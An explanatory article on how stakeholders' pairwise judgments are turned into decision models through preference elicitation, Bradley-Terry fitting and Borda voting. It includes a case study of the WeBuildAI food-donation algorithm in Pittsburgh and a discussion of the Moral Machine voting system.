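# How stakeholders' values are turned into decision models, and where the process fails

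## From people's judgments to a decision model

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they value. Since the late 2010s, researchers and a few organisations working with them have used it to build decision systems. They ask people to choose between pairs of cases, fit a formula to the answers, and use the formula to decide or advise on new cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) lists resolving dilemmas for self-driving cars, ranking kidney patients and supplying food banks among the tasks researchers have approached this way. The people who answer are stakeholders, meaning people or groups who run the system or are affected by it. The formula that predicts one person's choices is called a preference model.

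The methods used to build decision models from people's judgments are older than the practice itself. Statisticians have modelled paired comparisons since the 1920s, and the methods for merging many people's rankings come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Procaccia's Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) combines them under the name "virtual democracy", in which judgments are collected, a model of each person is learned, and the models' predictions are counted as votes.

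When a shop has a carload of bread that will soon expire, a food rescue organisation must choose which charity a volunteer will drive it to. Choosing the nearest charity gives the volunteer the shortest drive, but shops with food to spare tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest charity often serves people who need the bread less. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with a Pittsburgh non-profit and its stakeholders to build a system for this decision.

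### Why organisations ask

The organisation can use data to find how far away each charity is and how poor its neighbourhood is, but not how many extra miles of travel a poorer neighbourhood justifies. Lee and colleagues argue more generally that there is no "right" balance between efficiency and fairness for an optimiser to find, so a person has to set one. A program also needs a specific metric and threshold, which a mission statement can omit, and even people who agree on the principle tend to disagree about these.

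Lee and colleagues also give two other reasons for participation. It can make a policy legitimate, meaning that those who live under it have good reason to support it. And people often know things about their own needs that a developer does not. They cite Boston as a warning. Developers there wrote software to set school start times and tried to reduce racial disparities, but families and others pushed back because the design had missed values and constraints that mattered to them. The city never adopted the software.

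An organisation that accepts these reasons has seven jobs: choose whom to ask, choose the features, write the questions, fit a model to each person's answers, combine the models, turn the result into an operating rule, and monitor the rule in use. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, would have the organisation first decide whether to build the system at all.

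### Whom to ask, and about what

The food organisation could ask its dispatchers, the shops, the volunteers, the charities or the families who eat the bread. The choice matters because groups differ in their judgments. Reed and Gouda (2025) describe the same problem in heart research in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*. They report that most trials that rank outcomes by importance have relied on clinicians' rankings, although studies find that patients and physicians rank outcomes differently.

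A sampling method can bias a model toward some people's opinions without anyone intending it. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2025 textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, give the invented example of an assistant that learns from people who review papers for a conference. If its designers put most of their questions to reviewers who write long, prompt reviews, because that seems efficient, they will hear little from junior researchers, people who write slowly in a second language, and people with children to look after.

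Answering questions is also a fairly limited form of participation. Someone who answers fifty questions about bread influences the weights but has no say over what the questions are about. *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) questions whether structured elicitation amounts to participatory design, and sets out ten axes for judging how much non-technical people really participate.

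A decision model depends on its features, which are the measurable properties of a case that it may use, such as distance or poverty rate. A belief feature is one that stakeholders say should count. The model represents a charity only by its features, so a charity 4 miles away in a neighbourhood with 30% poverty becomes (4, 30).

Most features are proxies. The poverty rate, for example, describes a neighbourhood, but the people in the queue may be poorer or richer than their neighbours. Reed and Gouda give a medical example that is harder to fix. One patient has a heart attack, gets treatment and recovers almost fully, while another develops chronic heart failure and dies early. A single "heart attack" feature merges two events that patients would value very differently. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) cites a warning from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his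 co-authors that if the features represent the options badly, neither elicitation nor aggregation (combining several people's answers) can recover participants' true judgments. If a charity has no refrigerator and no feature records this, people can't be asked about it and the model can't take it into account, however carefully they answer.

Researchers cannot simply add every plausible feature. In discrete choice experiments, surveys in which health researchers ask people to choose between constructed profiles, Reed and Gouda put the usual limit at about four to seven attributes because respondents cannot keep more in mind.

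### Which questions to put

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and chooses which should come first. For the bread, the person might choose between donating to charity A, which is 4 miles away in a neighbourhood where 30% of people are poor, and charity B, which is 2 miles away in a neighbourhood where 10% are poor. Flanigan and Si call such a comparison local because it concerns one situation at a time. The choice is usually also forced, meaning the person must pick A or B even if torn or indifferent.

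It would be quicker to ask people for the weights directly. A weight is the number that sets how much a feature counts in the score, and a survey could have people rate the importance of distance and of poverty from 0 to 100. Reed and Gouda object that people rarely do anything like this in ordinary life, and that little theory supports either direct rating or the similar method of dividing 100 points among the features.

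A feature's "importance" has no fixed meaning until someone states the range of values the feature can take. Suppose a person would accept one extra mile of driving for every five additional percentage points of poverty, which a score can represent as −0.5 per mile and +0.1 per percentage point. In a city where distances run from 0 to 6 miles and poverty from 0 to 60%, distance can move the score by at most 3 and poverty by 6, so poverty is more important. In a rural region with the same poverty range but distances up to 24 miles, distance can move the score by 12, making it twice as important as poverty even though the person's trade-off has not changed. Someone who gives distance "40 out of 100" in both places has therefore expressed two different trade-offs, probably without noticing.

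People do seem to answer like this. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found in two experiments that direct importance ratings did not respond to the range. Weights from trade-off judgments did respond, as did swing weights, for which people judge the value of moving a feature from its worst level to its best. Both changed less than the theory requires. An earlier experimental paper, *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted too little. The bias was smaller, but not eliminated, when weights were inferred by regression from judgments about whole options instead of from direct ratio judgments. Fischer's trade-off judgments were also biased in another way, putting more weight on the most important feature than the other methods did.

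*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) provides separate evidence that comparing is easier than scoring. The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people on each task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. To count errors in both groups, they turned the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, comparing had an error of 17% and a median time of 84 seconds, against 46% and 305 seconds for scoring.

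It is less clear how far this carries over to values. Five of the tasks had correct answers, such as the area of a circle or the number of misspelled words. The other two, rating advertising taglines and search results, are closer to deciding who should get the bread. For those, the researchers could only measure how often people disagreed with one another, and the gaps were small: 29% against 31%, and 22% against 27%. Shah and colleagues also stress that one comparison yields a single bit of information, while a score out of 100 can take a hundred values. Comparisons are therefore better only if they are sufficiently less noisy. The researchers advise testing this on a few questions with known answers, which questions of values don't have.

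The strongest reason for using comparisons may be that they force a trade-off. A person rating criteria one by one can call all of them very important. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe*, the plan for a study of care programmes in several countries, gives this as a reason for using a choice experiment and swing weighting. But *Multicriteria decision analysis in the Italian healthcare context*, a 2026 review, found that nine of 19 studies still used direct rating, while only three used methods that infer weights from choices.

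Comparisons also depend on the ranges shown. Reed and Gouda point out that an investigator can shift the "relative importance" found in a choice experiment by showing wider or narrower ranges. Stating weights per unit (per mile, per percentage point) avoids the worst of these shifts.

People tire of answering questions, so the number to ask is a design choice. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) proposes a procedure that re-ranks the options after every answer, uses the current ranking to pick the next pair, and stops when further questions are no longer worth the effort. It suits a decision that needs only the best option from a known list. The food organisation will deal with different charities and shops next month, so it needs the weights themselves and can cut fewer questions.

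### Fitting a model to one person's answers

The simplest preference model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. Economists call the total a linear utility. With the weights above, charity A scores −0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 1, and charity B scores −0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.

Real people are not that regular. Show someone the same pair on two days and the answer may change. A random utility model allows for this by adding a random amount to each score every time the person compares, so that the option with the higher score usually wins but not always. If the random amounts follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing x over y works out as

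P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·(x − y)))

where x and y are the two lists of features, b is the list of weights, and b·(x − y) is the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model in its feature-based form. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so the model predicts that this person picks A about 73 times in 100. With no difference the formula gives 0.5, a coin toss.

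The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every charity's score changes nothing. The overall size of the weights measures how consistently a person chooses. Doubling both weights leaves the trade-off at one mile for five percentage points, but it doubles the lead to 2 and raises the probability of choosing A to 0.88. Small weights may mean that a person cares little about these features, or that they care a good deal but answer erratically, and the formula cannot distinguish the two.

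*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo and its independent rediscovery by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. The original model used no features and gave each player a single strength. The chance that i beats j was i's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Replacing the strength with a weighted sum of features lets the model predict a choice between two charities that nobody has compared.

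The Thurstone-Mosteller model, which goes back to Louis Thurstone's work of 1927, differs from Bradley-Terry only in the random part, which follows the normal distribution. The probability is then Φ(b·(x − y)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the noise is scaled so that the difference between two random amounts has variance 1. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the logistic curve. This gap mostly reflects the units, since the logistic curve is wider and the same answers produce larger weights under Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, and the choice between them is probably the least consequential one in the whole process. Lee and colleagues used Thurstone-Mosteller.

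Fitting means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. Suppose the person chose A. The weights −0.5 and +0.1 gave that answer a probability of 0.73. Weights of −1 per mile and +0.05 per percentage point would score A at −2.5 and B at −1.5, making that answer's probability only 0.27. The answer is nearly three times as probable under the first pair of weights. The computer multiplies such probabilities across all of the person's answers and adjusts the weights to maximise the product. Researchers usually leave some answers out of the fitting and measure the share of them that the fitted model predicts correctly, which is the held-out accuracy.

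A model that scores well on that test may still have the wrong formula. A linear utility lets a large enough difference in one feature make up for any difference in another. At these weights, a difference of 50 percentage points in poverty offsets 10 miles of driving. No choice of weights can represent a person who would never send a volunteer more than 10 miles, whatever the need. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports a similar problem from interviews with eleven stakeholders, who largely rejected a purely additive model when the researchers explained what it implied. Their weights on eleven objectives also differed widely, and one stakeholder declined to weight the environmental objectives at all, explaining that long professional experience made it hard to state general preferences about them.

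Bradley-Terry also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. The Stanford slides mention a reviewer who has just read two similar papers and is less interested in a third. A dispatcher who has sent two carloads of bread to one street that morning may likewise be less willing to send another.

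### Combining several people's models

Once each person has a model, the organisation has to combine their opinions into one list. For example, three people's models could each score the two earlier charities and a third, C, which is 9 miles away with 50% poverty.

| Model | Weight per mile | Weight per point of poverty | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
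| First person | −0.5 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Second person | −1.0 | +0.05 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −6.5 | B, A, C |
| Third person | −0.2 | +0.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 | C, A, B |

Each charity is ranked first once, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Borda count instead gives points for every place in the ranking. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0; with m options, the points run from m − 1 down to 0. A gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, C 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 and B 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. A, the only charity that nobody ranked last, has the most points and gets the bread.

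Lee and colleagues chose Borda partly for its simplicity and partly because it tolerates mistakes in the models. Procaccia explains this tolerance informally. If two options' Borda scores under people's true rankings are far enough apart, errors in predicting those rankings are unlikely to swap the options.

But the gap between Borda scores depends on which other charities are on the list. Suppose there is also a charity D, 9.5 miles away with 48% poverty. D is further than C and less poor, so all three models rank it below C, and it will not get the bread. But the third model places D between C and A, which widens C's lead over A in that model. With the four places now worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, A and C tie on 6. If charity E, at 10 miles and 48% poverty, is added too, C wins by 9 points to 8, even though each model still ranks A and C in the same order as before. An organisation that registers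 several remote charities in poor areas would shift its donations towards such areas, and might never realise that the voting rule caused the shift.

Borda also averages people's disagreements, whatever their reasons. The third person may think need should come first as a matter of justice, while the second may be worried that volunteers will quit. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* notes that few papers on participatory machine learning deal with stakeholders whose values conflict, and suggests that such systems may need channels for debate as well as a way to aggregate preferences.

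### From a ranking to a rule in daily use

A dispatcher still can't use the combined ranking as a decision rule, which Flanigan and Si define as giving an output for every possible input. The inputs include cases where the top charity is closed, two charities tie, or the donation is frozen meat. Somebody also has to decide whether the computer assigns the donation or only shows a shortlist to a person, and how far that person may depart from it.

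Even the rule "pick the highest score" adds something that no stakeholder supplied. The first person's model predicts that they would choose B over A 27 times in 100, but a rule that always picks the option with the higher score in that model would never pick B over A.

Lee and colleagues observe that once the rule is in use, each allocation may look inconsequential, but together they affect the welfare of the charities' clients and the work open to volunteers. Results can also feed back into later data. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford slides, a group that starts with a 10% advantage in the quality of help it gets has a 40% advantage after 15 rounds, because better help leads to more use, and more use to more data. A similar loop is easy to imagine here, since a charity that receives more food can stay open longer, which makes it available for more donations.

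### Two senses of divergence

The stated objective is what the organisation or its stakeholders said the system should achieve. A divergence is a gap between that objective and what the model or the working system does. It can arise at any stage.

| Stage | One way to diverge |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing whom to ask | Staff and volunteers answer; the families who eat the food do not |
| Choosing the features | Nothing records whether a charity can keep food cold |
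| Writing the questions | People who are torn must pick a side, and pick arbitrarily |
| Fitting a model | The formula adds everything up, while the person has a firm limit on distance |
| Combining the models | Charities with no chance of winning change which one wins |
| Turning the result into a rule | The top score always wins, so a close second never receives anything |
| Using and monitoring the rule | The poverty figures go out of date and nobody replaces them |

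Some of these gaps are misreports, where the model has the person's values wrong. Suppose the first person was tired and answered the last twenty questions by looking only at the mileage, so the fitted weight came out at −1.2 per mile instead of −0.5. Then A scores −1.8 and B scores −1.4, so the model picks B. If shown this result, the person would disagree with it. More or better questions might well correct the weight.

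In other cases the model has the values right, and people still get results they did not want. If the rule runs for a year with the first person's correct weights, every carload that comes down to A or B goes to A, because the distances stay the same and the poverty rates hardly change. The person did prefer A in that comparison, and would again. They may also have wanted B to get a turn, but they could not express that by answering questions about single carloads. More answers of the same kind would make the weights more exact, but A would still get every one of these carloads.

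Adding a feature for the number of weeks since a charity last received food would address this particular complaint. Other wishes are harder to express within a single case. Flanigan and Si discuss someone who wants a rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. What that person wants in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that trying to satisfy individual preferences over scarce places can hold back social and distributive justice. If they are right, following even a perfect record of what each person would choose can lead a system away from its objective.

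## Case study of a food donation algorithm built with its stakeholders

Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that matches surplus food from shops and canteens with recipient organisations, such as food pantries and shelters. It posts each trip on an app for volunteer drivers. At the time of the project, a few employees, called dispatchers, made every match by hand, and each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. About 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food.

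Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed the manager who matched food donations to organisations for *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (2017). She admitted that she could easily send food to the same place twice, and thought she might favour an organisation for picking up the phone or "because a kid smiled at me".

The non-profit wanted software that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread donations more equitably. Lee and colleagues defined equity as giving to recipients with greater need, and measured efficiency by the distance each donation travels. They asked stakeholders to set the balance between the two because the staff were unsure what it should be.

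The researchers recruited donors, recipient organisations and volunteers through the non-profit's email list. They kept the groups small to study each person closely. The study began with 23 participants: all three employees who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The sessions ran over a year. Fifteen people finished all the individual sessions, and eight dropped out early because their jobs or schedules changed. All three employees stayed, but only two of the six donors did.

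### Choosing the features

The features came from the 2017 interviews. Lee and colleagues took the factors that people had mentioned most often and kept those with reliable data. This left eight:

- travel time
- the number of clients the recipient organisation serves
- the neighbourhood's access to fresh food
- its median household income
- its poverty rate
- the weeks since the organisation last received a donation
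- its total donations over the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat

Two of these record past donations, so participants could ask for organisations to take turns. They could not have done this if the questions had described only distance and need. But the eight do not include how fast an organisation can hand food out, which interviewees had also stressed and which matters a lot when the food is about to expire.

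The researchers left out each organisation's type and address, because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age and prompt biased answers. As a result, participants could not give a homeless shelter priority over an animal shelter, even though one of the recipient organisations taking part was an animal shelter.

The model included neighbourhood income and poverty even though some stakeholders had already questioned the measures of need. One recipient organisation told Lee, Kim and Lizarondo that neighbourhood income is misleading for people whom gentrification has forced to move. Three stakeholders declined to rank the factors of need, and one of them asked how anyone could compare ten years of hunger with ten weeks.

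### Two models for each person

Each participant who stayed built two models, one by answering comparisons and one by writing rules. Lee and colleagues wanted people to go back and forth between cases and principles until the two were consistent. Comparisons would show people situations they hadn't considered, writing rules would make them settle on a policy, and new comparisons would test that policy.

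In the first session, people spent an hour on 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs, thinking aloud as they chose. The researchers then fitted a linear model to each person's answers. They also tried curved utility functions, decision trees and neural networks, but kept the linear model because it predicted well and was the easiest to explain.

The researchers knew that the linear model misrepresented several participants, who wanted medium-sized organisations to come first, because a single linear weight on size can only favour the largest or the smallest. Adding a squared term for each feature captured such views better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, probably because it doubled the number of weights to be learned from the same few dozen answers.

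In the second session, participants gave points to different levels of each feature, tried the scores on three to five pairs, and adjusted them. One volunteer had favoured small organisations in some comparisons and large ones in others. Writing a rule led her to decide that size should not count. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

Before the third session, each participant answered 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed them graphs of their two models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every comparison where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants learned which model was which only after choosing the one that better represented them. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model, and five chose the hand-written one.

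Lee and colleagues report accuracy on the fresh comparisons for 14 of these people. The learned models averaged 83% and the hand-written ones 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people and less accurate for three, with one tie. One volunteer's learned model predicted only 56% of the answers, barely better than chance, while their hand-written rule predicted 80%. One answer in 50 changes accuracy by two percentage points, so the smaller gaps mean very little.

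The test also favoured the learned models. Many people had retrained their model after writing their rules, so the model reflected their more recent thinking. The test also used the same kind of question that the models had learned from, so if a person's comparisons differed from their principles, their hand-written rule would look inaccurate.

This seems to have happened with one man from a recipient organisation. His learned model predicted 90% of his answers and his rule only 76%, but he chose the rule. He did not trust his own comparisons, so the model's accuracy in predicting them was little reason to prefer it. He also thought a policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

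The other four who chose their rules mostly did so because the learned model had picked up patterns they disagreed with, such as a steadily rising weight on organisation size. They could reject these patterns because the researchers had shown them the model; they could not have identified them from an accuracy score.

The difference between one employee's two models is harder to call an error. Making comparisons reminded her of her daily work, and the model trained on them emphasised practical matters like travel time. When she wrote rules, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but she chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

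Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules makes people think abstractly and perhaps idealistically, while comparisons bring in emotion and everyday constraints. This fits other participants' remarks, as many found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, and one volunteer called scoring "robotic". The evidence is thin, though, because everyone began with comparisons, so any differences may come from having thought about the problem for longer rather than from the method. If the researchers are right, whoever picks the method also influences the balance between equity and efficiency, which the stakeholders were supposed to set.

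### The vote and the dispatcher's screen

For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings. Five participants discussed the method at a workshop, and the others gave their views in later interviews. Several liked it because every organisation received a score, and some called it democratic. Three had difficulty thinking of any alternative, so their approval is weak evidence of how Borda compares with other voting rules.

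The researchers also asked participants how much influence each group should have, and all but one wanted it to depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the non-profit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The staff know the whole operation. Donors, who have no further part once the food leaves their premises, generally ranked themselves last too.

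Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so individuals had very unequal influence. Out of 100 votes, each of the three employees had about 15, each recipient organisation 3, each volunteer slightly more than 3, and each donor just under 2. The employee who had set her more idealistic rules aside had as much say as five recipient organisations. The final algorithm used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who left before the session for reviewing the models. By these shares, those eight people held about 20 of the 100 votes.

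Recipient organisations voted on who would get food, so they had a reason to misstate their preferences. Lee and colleagues think it virtually impossible to benefit from this, since each model is used in many decisions that nobody can foresee. That seems too confident, because an organisation's size and neighbourhood rarely change. A large pantry that exaggerated the importance of size would gain slightly on almost every donation, though with 3 votes in 100 it would not gain much.

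The dispatcher saw the top 12 organisations and made the final choice. For each organisation, the screen showed its Borda score as a share of the maximum possible and its average rank within each stakeholder group. It also highlighted any feature on which the organisation was in the top 10%. Lee and colleagues wanted participants to see how their input had counted, and dispatchers to know where the groups disagreed.

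Almost everyone was glad that a person would decide. One employee pointed out that a computer would never know that people at a particular place love peaches and make pies with them. Seven participants also asked to see each group's first choice, because the top 12 often left out every group's favourite. The Borda count can easily produce this result, since an organisation that every group ranks fairly high can beat one that only one group ranks first.

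### Trust, and what the staff found out

All participants interviewed at the end said that the non-profit's openness and its inclusion of several groups had improved their trust in the algorithm and the organisation. Eight felt more positive or sympathetic towards the organisation, some because they had discovered how hard the decisions were.

One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the organisation less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair, but she wondered whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had.

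These views come from paid volunteers who had met the researchers repeatedly over a year. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. An organisation that only received the food would not have that reason to think it fair, and the researchers did not ask any such organisation for its views.

The models also revealed disagreements among the employees, who had been working from the same broad mission. Some gave priority to medium-sized organisations and others to large ones, and they differed on poverty, income and food access. The employees had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short trips. Some did, but others gave recipients' needs equal weight. One employee concluded that she had probably been hearing mostly from the people who complained. The non-profit could have used these findings without running the algorithm.

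### Replaying five months of donations

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the non-profit had handled between March and August 2018. For each donation, the algorithm excluded recipients that did not take that type of food or would not be open long enough, then chose among the rest. The researchers compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
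| --- | --- | --- |
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = all receive the same, 100 = one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's neighbourhood | $42,255 | $40,275 |
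| Median distance per donation | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The largest improvements are in how evenly the donations were spread, but the stated definition of equity was about need. Choosing recipients at random, which ignores need, spread donations more evenly (a Gini index of 32) than the algorithm did (42). The index also counts carloads, not people, so an after-school programme with 20 clients counts the same as a pantry with 500.

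The poverty and income figures are closer to the objective but show smaller gains. The dispatchers' choices had roughly matched the mix of neighbourhoods in the database, as random choices would. With the algorithm, the median poverty rate of the neighbourhoods chosen was 3.3 percentage points higher.

The shorter distance is surprising, because the non-profit had feared that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives. A plausible explanation is that dispatchers working from memory missed options that were both fairer and closer, which a program can find by considering every eligible organisation. But part of the gain may arise because, in the replay, every organisation that was open and took the right type of food accepted it. The dispatchers' record shows where food went after some organisations had refused it or failed to answer the phone.

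A replay can expose a rule that would have sent everything to one pantry or across the county, but it can't show whether the food would have arrived. One volunteer told Lee, Kim and Lizarondo that she seldom went beyond her usual area, and that in some parts of the city she did not like leaving her son in the car while she unloaded. If no volunteer accepts a trip to a poorer neighbourhood, the gain in the table disappears and the food may go to waste. Dispatchers could also pick a recipient they have long favoured from the 12 suggestions.

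The replay did not compare the algorithm with a simple rule written by a programmer, such as choosing the organisation within five miles that has waited longest. It therefore can't separate the benefit of the stakeholders' judgments from the benefit of using a computer that keeps track of every organisation.

### Whose judgments were missing

The people who eat the food built no models. Lee and colleagues say this was because the questions were about running the service, clients generally don't know how the food reaches the pantry, and the non-profit, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead.

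The 2017 interviews give some reason to doubt that staff were good substitutes for clients. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed five clients at one food pantry, and all five thought that organisations in greater need should have a better chance of receiving food. Most recipient organisations agreed at first but became reluctant when asked to say whose need was greater, and the researchers concluded that most of them leaned towards equal chances in practice. Five short interviews prove little about clients in general, but they suggest that clients and their representatives differed on how to distribute food, which the algorithm was meant to decide.

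The 2019 participants were also self-selected, and all but one were white. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. In 2017 a Black volunteer had objected to sending food to the nearest recipient because Black residents did not live close to the donors, "so again we are pushed out", but nobody from that community helped set the weight on distance in 2019. Lee and colleagues say the sample reflects the volunteers and non-profit staff of Pittsburgh and that they would recruit minority participants directly in the next round.

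### What went into use

In 2019 Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the system and involve more people, including clients. No published account appears to describe the stakeholders' models being used to rank live donations. In his spring 2026 lecture, Procaccia, a co-author, still used the historical data to show the project's performance.

In 2024 Food Rescue Hero, the software platform used by 412 Food Rescue and similar organisations, introduced Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that gives dispatchers a ranked list. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to research with *WeBuildAI*'s first author, Min Kyung Lee, and Jonathan Lynn. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are near the donor or have not received anything for a while. A dispatcher then chooses the recipient. The description does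 not mention personal models or voting.

The live tool also leaves out need. The platform's developers considered using data on food insecurity by postal area, but the data had gaps, and they did not want the tool to work better in some cities than in others. They don't discuss the census figures on poverty and income that the 2019 algorithm used. Equity in the live tool therefore means mainly that organisations take turns. In the 2019 study, the staff weighted travel time and the last donation well above everything else, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. The live tool is closer to the staff's models than to any other group's, although the developers said they left out need because of the data.

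Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports for Food Rescue Hero that sites in the lowest quarter by number of deliveries have doubled their count since the launch. This is evidence from real deliveries, which the replay could not provide. But the algorithm may not have caused the increase, since sites selected for a low count tend to rise anyway and total donations may have grown. The increase may also be small, since a site that goes from one delivery to two has doubled. Ridge also argues that balancing efficiency and equity takes a human being, which leaves the task with the dispatcher, as it was before the project.

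412 Food Rescue has worked with researchers on *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security*, and since May 2025 it has used the tool described in *RescueLens* (2025) to sort volunteers' comments and find the donors who cause the most problems. Reluctance to use research software therefore doesn't explain the outcome, but scale may partly explain it. In 2023 the platform's users supplied almost 3,000 non-profits, and it isn't obvious that models of 23 people in Pittsburgh should determine where food goes in another city. Repeating a year of sessions in each city would be expensive.

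Another co-author, Alexandros Psomas, later helped automate a similar service without asking anyone for weights. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the system, which went live in April 2024 for an Indiana non-profit that sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks. The program finds the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination, then picks whichever has received less food per person served. A food bank can refuse the load, and after five refusals a human takes over.

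The researchers proved that this rule never makes a driver travel more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes through a food bank. The food bank nearest the start is no further away than the length of that route, so going there and back adds at most twice the route's length to the direct drive, which is no longer than the route. The same argument covers the food bank nearest the destination. In simulations for Indiana, drivers travelled on average only 12% further than the shortest route, and food per person was nearly equal across food banks. Equal food per person was the researchers' own definition of fairness, and it assumes that every food-insecure person is equally in need.

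## Survey data and simulated votes on combining many people's models

The Pittsburgh system had 23 voters, and the researchers spent a year with them. Other projects have applied the same idea to much larger groups, whose members answer a few questions online and never see their own models. These participants can't correct a model that misrepresents them, so more depends on how researchers combine the models.

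Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning behind virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. Ideally, people would vote on every decision, but nobody can vote on a hundred food donations a day, so the learned models vote for them. Kahng and colleagues judge the outcome by whether it matches the result of a vote by the real people, which leaves open whether voting is a good way to decide.

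### A voting system built from 1.3 million people's answers

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to self-driving cars. Its data came from Moral Machine, a website where users see a car with failed brakes and choose which of two groups it should sacrifice. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

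The 23 features of each option are whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the total number of victims, and the number of each of 20 types of character, such as a male athlete, a female doctor or a dog. The researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers, which produced one list of 23 weights for each of 1.3 million people.

Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights, because many different sets of weights would usually fit one person's answers perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew, with 20 voters, 20 features and five options. After 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models produced the same winner as the true weights 75% of the time, and after 100 comparisons, 88%. The researchers accept that 14 may be too few, but they expect much of the error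 to cancel out across so many voters. They also point to later work that treats everyone's weights as draws from a common distribution, so each person's model is also informed by other people's answers. This improves predictions, though it presumably also pulls an unusual person's model towards the norm.

A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged the models' weights in advance to make one summary model. In a dilemma, the car would score each option with the average weights and pick the one with the highest score.

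Voting rules often disagree about who has won, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule doesn't matter here. The summary model has a random part, so it produces many different rankings of the same options, and the researchers treat these as the ballots of an electorate. Option A "swap-dominates" option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. With three options, for example, the ranking A, B, C must be at least as common as B, A, C, and the same must hold for the other two pairs of rankings. In a Thurstone-Mosteller or Bradley-Terry type of model, the option with the higher score always swap-dominates the other. The top-scoring option therefore wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Most familiar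 rules qualify, including Borda and simple plurality.

The theorem applies only after the researchers have averaged the weights, which removes the real disagreements between people. The imaginary electorate varies at random around one average person. In the earlier food example, two of the three people rank charity C above charity B. Yet the average weights of all three are −0.57 per mile and +0.083 per percentage point of poverty, so B scores −0.3 and C scores −0.93, and all the rules would choose B over C. The second person's weight on distance is the largest and moves the average most. Since people who answer consistently get larger weights, averaging also gives them more influence.

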